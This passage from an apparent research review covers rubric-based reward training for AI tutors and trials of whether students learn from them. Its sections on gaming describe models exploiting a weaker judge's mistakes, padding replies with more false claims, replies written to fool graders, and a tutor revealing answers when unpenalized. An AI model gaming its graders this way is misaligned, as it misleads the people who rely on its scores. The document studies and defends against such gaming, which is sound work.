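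To measure gaming, they compared scores from GPT-4o-mini, the "proxy" judge that supplied the training rewards, with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger "gold" judge from another company. Claude costs 20 times as much per token, so they used it only to grade test responses every 20 steps. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. As in the runs without dropout, the sign of gaming is that the proxy score rises while the gold score falls.

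These are averages for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training. Undeserved credit is the share of all criteria that the proxy credited and the gold judge rejected:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: gold score | Medicine: undeserved credit | Science: gold score | Science: undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
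| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

The best gold scores during training differed much less. In medicine, the peak was 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who can regularly check scores with a stronger judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

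In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the responses gave an even lower score (27.0), perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria.

Dropout works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If a rubric rewards encouragement in three places, dropping half of the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. The researchers' *block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the encouragement reward disappears about half the time. This raised the gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes, though nearly all of these settings had only one training run.

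Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. It also treats points earned through a trick the same as points earned by meeting an essential requirement, so a correct diagnosis that earns its points from one criterion gets a less steady reward too. If leaking the answer normally cancels all other credit, dropping that criterion would leave leaks unpenalized at some steps. A developer could exempt such criteria from dropout, an option the researchers mention but didn't test. Conjunctive groups and failure clauses need the same care, because they become ineffective when dropout removes a key requirement.

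### Giving more of the checking to programs

A judge's mistakes matter less if it makes fewer decisions. Yu and colleagues use a model to extract a value from the response and a program to compare it with the correct value. About 61% of the criteria in their grading data could be checked this way.

To see whether it made gaming harder, they built 1,000 faulty responses. Some worked through a problem without giving a final answer, and others deliberately tried to fool the grader. These are the results for ordinary responses and for those two kinds of faulty ones:

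| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks the extracted value | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Model judges every criterion | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Program checks, but the model sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The three methods look equally good on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the difference. The advantage of using a program is modest, but a model can exploit any undeserved credit repeatedly during training.

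An attacker can still fool the model that extracts a value for the program to check, even when the program's comparison is exact. When responses were written to fool it, the grader gave undeserved credit 21.4% of the time on criteria with a program check and 13.7% of the time on criteria left to judgment. The two sets of criteria differed, so these rates don't show that judgment is safer. The method also required training the grading model, which raised its accuracy from 72% to 95%, measured against verdicts from leading models.

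These experiments used questions about images. For the fractions tutor, a model could list every calculation in a reply, and a program could check whether each one is correct and whether any result equals 5/6. That would catch "five sixths" written in words, which a text search for "5/6" would miss. The model shouldn't be given the answer, or it might list 5/6 when the tutor had stopped at 3/6 + 2/6. But no program can decide whether a question gives this student a reason to distrust her method.

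### Checking the trained model

Someone who has to decide whether to use the trained tutor can run five checks, each aimed at a different failure:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another model family grades the replies on the training rubric | Its score stalls while the training judge's keeps rising | The tutor has learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes |
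| A judge applies held-out criteria | Scores rise on the training criteria but not on these | The tutor meets the list without meeting the wider standard |
| Judges compare trained and untrained replies without a rubric | They prefer the untrained tutor | The rubric omits something important or gives it too little weight |
| Someone counts words, claims and false claims per reply | All three rise | The tutor is padding its replies and making more errors |
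| Teachers read a sample without knowing which tutor wrote it | They reject replies that the judges liked | The judges share a blind spot |

The first check needs a different model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that related models often have the same gaps in knowledge, which can inflate scores. The check should also cover several points in training, since a single score at the end can't show whether the score peaked earlier.

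Held-out criteria work best if someone other than the rubric's author writes them before training. They should cover faults as well as merits. Once the developer has used them to improve the rubric, she needs new held-out criteria.

Judges comparing replies without a rubric should see each pair in both orders, as in the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues. The developer should also try instructions that don't mention length, in case the result depends on the instructions' wording.

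Simple counts, such as reply length, are easy to make and often reveal gaming. With the weaker training judge, the medical answers in that study grew to 4.1 times their original length. But the developer has to compare counts for replies to the same prompt. When each prompt was tracked separately, false claims increased as the model met more criteria. Pooling all the prompts hid this increase, and could even make it look like a decrease, because hard prompts produced both low scores and many errors.

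Teachers' time is the most expensive part, so the sample will be small. If teachers prefer the trained tutor in 60 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Teachers could also read replies where the other checks disagree, which is a good way to find faults, but those replies shouldn't count towards the percentage. Whole conversations are better than single replies because they show whether the tutor follows up well.

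### When the better judge is also a language model

The first three checks, and most studies of these remedies, use a language model as the better judge. If that model makes the same mistakes as the training judge, both will approve the same bad replies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families add to each other. They had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

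effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that gives 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. If the same correlation held for a panel of three, it would be worth about 1.7 votes.

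Those items were chosen partly because people disagree about them, and grading a tutor is a different task. But Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern with rubrics. On all seven sets of material that people had rated mostly on scales, including essays by language learners, the judges agreed with each other more than with the people. For the essays, agreement on a kappa-type measure was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 with people. Language models also repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities rather than text. If the errors had been independent, about half would have matched. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

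Some of this may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, since most of the judges were stricter than the raters on nearly every set. The pattern also isn't inevitable, since a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the exact essay rating about as often as the human raters matched each other.

When a stronger judge rejects credit that the training judge gave, that is still useful evidence of gaming, and the true amount is probably higher because the two judges share some errors. For the same reason, the developer learns much less when both judges approve. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study agreed reasonably well with human experts, but it was grading answers from older GPT-4 models that hadn't been trained against those rubrics. It could be less accurate on answers from models trained to score well with a judge.

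Planting biases deliberately, as Wang and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem. Because the researchers know which feature earns undeserved points, they can test a remedy without relying on a stronger model to identify gaming. This works only for faults that someone has thought to plant.

For everything else, people have to label some of the replies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It recommends measuring the error rate separately for each combination of judge and model, using answers whose correctness is known. A developer who changes either the tutor or the judge therefore needs new labels from teachers, including for replies that every judge approved.

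## Checking whether students learn

A tutor can pass every check on its replies without teaching anyone anything, because those checks cover only what the tutor writes. The fractions student might work out the question about 2/5 and 1/2, guess, ask again for the answer or close the window. Later she might add 1/4 and 2/5 on her own, cope better with the next topic, or score higher at the end of the year. These later results matter more to a school, but they take longer to measure and depend on many things besides the tutor.

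Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues surveyed, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only one tested whether students' learning lasted or carried over to new material.

### What students do when the tutor holds back

Khan Academy expects that a good tutor makes students think, that thinking builds skills, and that skills raise test scores. Udeshi and colleagues therefore track two main measures. *Cognitive engagement*, rated by a judge model, is whether the student reasons and explains instead of just asking for the answer. *Next-item correctness* is how often a student who has used Khanmigo gets the next question right without its help. To compare two versions of Khanmigo, they usually assign conversations to one or the other at random for a week or two.

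One experiment changed the role of a second model that checks the student's maths before Khanmigo replies. This model had also been giving Khanmigo advice about what to say, which the researchers thought was outweighing Khanmigo's main instructions. When they limited it to checking the maths, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5% less often, but cognitive engagement fell by 18.1%. Based on observation, they explained the fall by saying that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. Conversations also became about 8% longer, which is consistent with that explanation. The fall in engagement may therefore come partly from students who had always wanted the answer and now had to ask more than once.

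The researchers list only the statistically significant changes from each experiment, and next-item correctness isn't among them for this one. Their other experiments follow a similar pattern:

| Change to Khanmigo | Answers given away | Cognitive engagement | Next question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths checker gives less advice | −85.5% | −18.1% | None listed |
| Tutor knows the student's level | −55.2% | None listed | None listed |
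| Newer model writes the replies | −96.7% | None listed | None listed |
| Newer model checks the maths | None listed | +19.3% | +3.4% |
| Tutor reviews earlier skills and gives a worked example | None listed | None listed | +2.7% |

Three changes stopped Khanmigo giving away answers, and two others helped students with the next question. None of the five has a listed effect on the other outcome.

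These experiments don't rule out that giving away answers does harm. The margins of error on the two gains in correctness are about as large as the gains themselves, so the experiments could easily miss an improvement of two or three percent. When Khanmigo refuses to give an answer, students can also get to the solution through step-by-step hints and worked examples in the same exercise. The measure covers only students who go on to try another question alone in the same session, so if a stricter tutor makes some students give up, the figure could change even if nobody has learned more or less.

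The gains do add up. Over five months and more than 40 experiments, next-item correctness rose by 10% and cognitive engagement by 14%.

A tutor's advice can also fail because students ignore it. Niousha and colleagues measured this with 10,235 code submissions from Berkeley's introductory programming course. When a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could revise and resubmit as often as she liked. A judge model compared each submission with the next one and labeled whether each sentence of the tutor's feedback had influenced the revision and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly.

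The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the second started by picking out likely misconceptions from a list that the instructors had written, and aimed its feedback at those. The last two rows give the range across five assignments:

| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
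| Gives proper guidance | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Makes the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Feedback that students used | 64–74% | 81–86% |
| Used feedback that they applied correctly | 26–60% | 52–56% |

The second tutor scored at most a few points higher on the teaching criteria, but students used more of its feedback on every assignment, by 9 to 21 percentage points. They also applied it correctly far more often on the first two assignments. That advantage disappeared on the later, harder assignments and reversed on one of them.

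The two tutors had different students in different years, so the gap may not be entirely due to the tutor. The judge also can't distinguish a student who followed the advice from one who found the same fix herself.

Students can apply feedback correctly without learning from it. With the 2025 tutor, they correctly applied 79% of the feedback they used when it revealed the answer, probably because they copied it, and 53% when it didn't. A tutor rewarded for students' immediate success would learn to reveal answers, as the ETH Zurich tutor did when it wasn't penalized for doing so.

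The researchers also asked students to rate the feedback, and concluded that the ratings were more strongly associated with use of the feedback than with the teaching criteria. The evidence for this is weak, because the two sets of measures predicted the ratings almost equally badly by the researchers' own measure of fit.

### From one topic to the next

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a seven-week trial of LearnLM in 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The students worked through short maths units on the Eedi platform and received help if they got the first question of a unit wrong.

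The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, with a human tutor checking each of its messages before it was sent, so the same students had both kinds of tutoring. LearnLM's instructions were to guide the student with questions without revealing the answer, and they included the likely misconception behind the student's mistake.

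| Students who succeeded | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

Students helped by human tutors outscored students given hints by about 26 points on a second attempt at the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Some of the larger gap may have come from students entering an answer they had just reached with the tutor, as the simulated student in the ETH study could copy from its conversation. A developer who measured only the second attempt would greatly overestimate how much students had learned from tutoring.

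Students did 5.5 points better on the next topic after working with LearnLM than after working with a human tutor. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative, but the estimated probability that LearnLM was better is 93.6%. LearnLM's lead over hints is much more certain. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

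The tutors' supervision affects how to interpret these numbers. Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review of the other drafts found only five factual errors. But 44.3% of the tutors' edits, affecting about one in nine of all drafts, eased the pace to avoid exasperating the student. One tutor said LearnLM asked students who already had the answer to explore why it was right, when they just wanted to move on. All five tutors interviewed raised the problem of pace. Nobody knows how many students would have given up if they had received the unedited messages.

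The trial also had no group taught by an ordinary model under the same supervision, so it can't show that training LearnLM to teach produced the benefit. It does support using LearnLM with a teacher watching.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI tutors that worked without supervision. The jobs platform Handshake recruited and paid 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, to prepare for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Each session began with a 27-question test. The participant then spent an hour with one of the AI tutors, with an experienced human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. A second test covered the same skills with new questions.

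After adjusting for first-test scores, participants with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly one and a half to two extra correct answers. Participants with human tutors gained about as much as those with AI tutors. But the videos are a weak comparison, because an hour of practice questions without a tutor might also have helped.

Unusually, the study has both expert judgments and learning results for the same AI tutors. Another 51 GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans that the AI tutors wrote from students' first tests, using criteria such as whether the plan addressed the student's errors and whether the practice problems were correct. They clearly preferred some AI tutors to others, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models did especially well.

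Students' average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points across the 12 tutors that taught both maths and verbal reasoning, and a test found no significant difference among the tutors (p = 0.755). Opus 5, one of the experts' favourites, had the third-lowest average gain, at 12.6 points, while an older Opus model had the highest. The researchers don't report a correlation between the experts' ranking and the gains.

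There were too few sessions to measure differences between tutors reliably. Each tutor's average has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so 12 equally good tutors would have produced nearly as much spread by chance as these did. Detecting a true difference of 2 points between two tutors would take roughly 1,000 sessions with each, and most tutors had about 160. Better lesson plans may well produce more learning, but samples of this size couldn't show it after an hour of tutoring.

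Two other comparisons in the study are also inconclusive. The researchers counted six teaching moves in the conversations, using a rule that searches for certain words. Every AI tutor asked the student to try a problem within its first five messages in at least 59% of sessions, while the human tutors did so in 10% and still taught about as well. But the human sessions were spoken, and the rule may miss what people do in speech.

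The other comparison was between short prompts and longer ones that told the tutor to let students attempt a problem before giving hints, help them find their own mistakes and ask them to explain their reasoning. In a pilot, students gained less with the longer prompts (8.9 points) than with the short ones (14.3). In later comparisons with two other models, students gained 3 to 5 points more with the longer prompts. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the later groups took part at different times.

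The best evidence that a tutor's behaviour affects learning is still the school maths experiment that Pisan summarised, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Northcutt and colleagues cite it as a reason for testing students without AI. Students who used the guarded tutor largely avoided the later loss in scores that came with the unguarded chatbot. The experiment therefore supports holding back answers mainly as protection against that loss, rather than as a way to raise scores above those of students who had no AI.

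### A term or a year

The longest test of a tutor set up to coach took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students who used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions over two school years. According to the trial's registered plan, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (Oreopoulos, 2026), the year groups that took part were chosen at random within each school.

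Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the middle of the national range to about the 53rd percentile. The researchers note that Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains. The plan was to give every student in the programme the Khanmigo tutor, so the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice.

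Khanmigo may have added little because students hardly used it. Although 96% of them tried it, the median student wrote to it on just one practice day in three, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. According to Chalkbeat, many students also wrote about other things or tried to persuade Khanmigo to give them the answer.

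In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, instead stresses the estimate for a full year of active participation, 0.14 standard deviations. That is a fair guide to what the programme might do in a school that gets students to take part, but getting them to take part was the hard part, and the estimate doesn't isolate the tutor's effect.

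Another AI tutoring programme had the same problem as Khanmigo. A Stanford team studied it in two high-poverty districts, where students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. According to LA School Report, they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. One of the researchers told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), that students never came close to using the tutor enough for the team to find out whether it worked.

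*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors received an AI assistant for their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for others.

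The assistant seems to have displaced other work. Participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and students who used the assistant were more likely to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

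This result is a warning that a tutor can take students away from activities that were already helping them, and no rubric for the tutor's replies would measure that. It isn't evidence against training a model to teach, because the trial tested access to an assistant rather than any particular way of teaching. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and each instructor chose whether it should tutor students or instruct them directly. With only 15 instructors in each group, differences between instructors could also have affected the estimate.

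*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the Maryland trial with a study of Goblins, a maths practice website used by about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped by text, voice and a shared whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who solved fewer or none. They may have been more motivated, since nobody assigned them to practise more. Notably, half of the students practised that much. Jing Liu, who worked on both studies, thinks it helped that students could talk aloud, in several languages, to a cartoon of their own teacher.

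Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from November, counts 52 studies designed to measure the causal effects of AI in schools, up from 20 in March. The March review had no studies of AI for students in American schools, and the November review adds five. The reviewers still advise against generalising broadly from the findings. The new studies date from June 2026 or earlier, so the review does not include the Tennessee or Maryland results.

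### Three reasons for a weak result

Suppose a school gives its students a tutor trained on the fractions rubric, and their marks don't improve. The rubric may have the wrong criteria, so that students answer questions about 2/5 and 1/2 that seem good but teach them no more than a worked example would. Or the criteria may be sound, but the tutor meets them only superficially, with vague remarks that a judge accepts as a diagnosis. Or the tutor may have taught well, but the students didn't take part. The first problem calls for rewriting the criteria, the second for fixing the training, and the third for changing how the school uses the tutor.

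Lack of engagement has the strongest support so far, at least for schools. Suppose a conversation after a mistake makes a student 10 percentage points more likely to get a similar question right. If she starts one in 17% of the sessions where she makes a mistake, the average benefit across those sessions is 1.7 points. Increasing the benefit of each conversation to 15 points would add less than a point to that average, while getting her to start conversations in twice as many of those sessions would add 1.7.

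It is hard to tell whether students learn from a tutor by comparing those who use it a lot with those who use it little. Khan Academy's main measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, and Udeshi and colleagues think this is because the students who practise in the holidays are the motivated ones. In StudentBench's maths sessions, students whose tutor replied faster wrote more messages, those who wrote more did more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice gained more. But across the 12 tutors, reply speed was unrelated to average gain.

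Engagement alone isn't enough, either. Adak and colleagues describe a tutor called Ruffle&Riley that engaged students more than reading did but had no significant advantage over it in short-term learning. In StudentBench, paid participants spent the full hour with their tutors, and the researchers excluded sessions with very little activity. The tutors that experts rated highly still had no detectable lead in learning.

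So the criteria may be wrong, or at least incomplete. One of Khan Academy's successful changes suggests this. A student working on two-digit multiplication asked for help because she didn't know how to start. The old version of Khanmigo asked her what 30 times 40 was. The new version detected that she was weak on an earlier skill, suggested reviewing it, worked through 23 × 14 in full and then invited her to try her own problem. The old reply would score higher on many tutoring rubrics because it was shorter, asked a question and left the work to her. Yet students with the new version did slightly better on the next question.

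The choice of problem may matter as much as the help a student gets with it. Adak and colleagues cite a five-month study in high schools in which a trained system chose each next problem for some students, while others followed a fixed sequence. The first group did better on an unassisted final exam. A rubric that grades replies can't credit a system for choosing problems well.

Trials with students have tested surface compliance less than the other explanations. None of them set out to test a tutor trained against a teaching rubric, where the problem should be worst. The British trial offers some reassurance about LearnLM, since experienced teachers read every draft and sent most of them unchanged. Khan Academy's judge misses some of the answers that the tutor gives away, so the 85.5% fall might overstate the real change. But students kept asking for answers, which suggests that the fall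 was mostly real, because they would have had little reason to keep asking if the tutor was still giving them.

One trial could distinguish the three explanations. A school system would randomly give some students a tutor trained on a rubric and others the same model without that training, with class time set aside for both. Teachers would read a sample of the conversations without knowing which tutor each came from, and some weeks later all students would take a test without AI. If the judge's scores differ but the teachers see no real difference, the training has produced surface compliance. If the teachers see better teaching, and the students answer the tutor's questions but learn no more than the other group, the problem is the criteria. If the students mostly ignore both tutors, the trial will provide little evidence about either one.

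The difficulty is size. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

students per group ≈ 15.7 / (difference in standard deviations)².

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400 students in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.07, about what the whole programme in Tennessee achieved in a year, would require 3,200 per group, or around 1,600 if earlier test scores accounted for half of the variation. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise these numbers.

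A platform with many students could do part of this with little extra work. Khan Academy already assigns most conversations at random to a version of its tutor, and could ask students a similar question a month later. It would have to assign each student to one version for the whole month, as it does now for large changes to the interface. Otherwise a student could learn to compare fractions from one version on Monday and use another on Friday, and Khan Academy would wrongly credit the second version.
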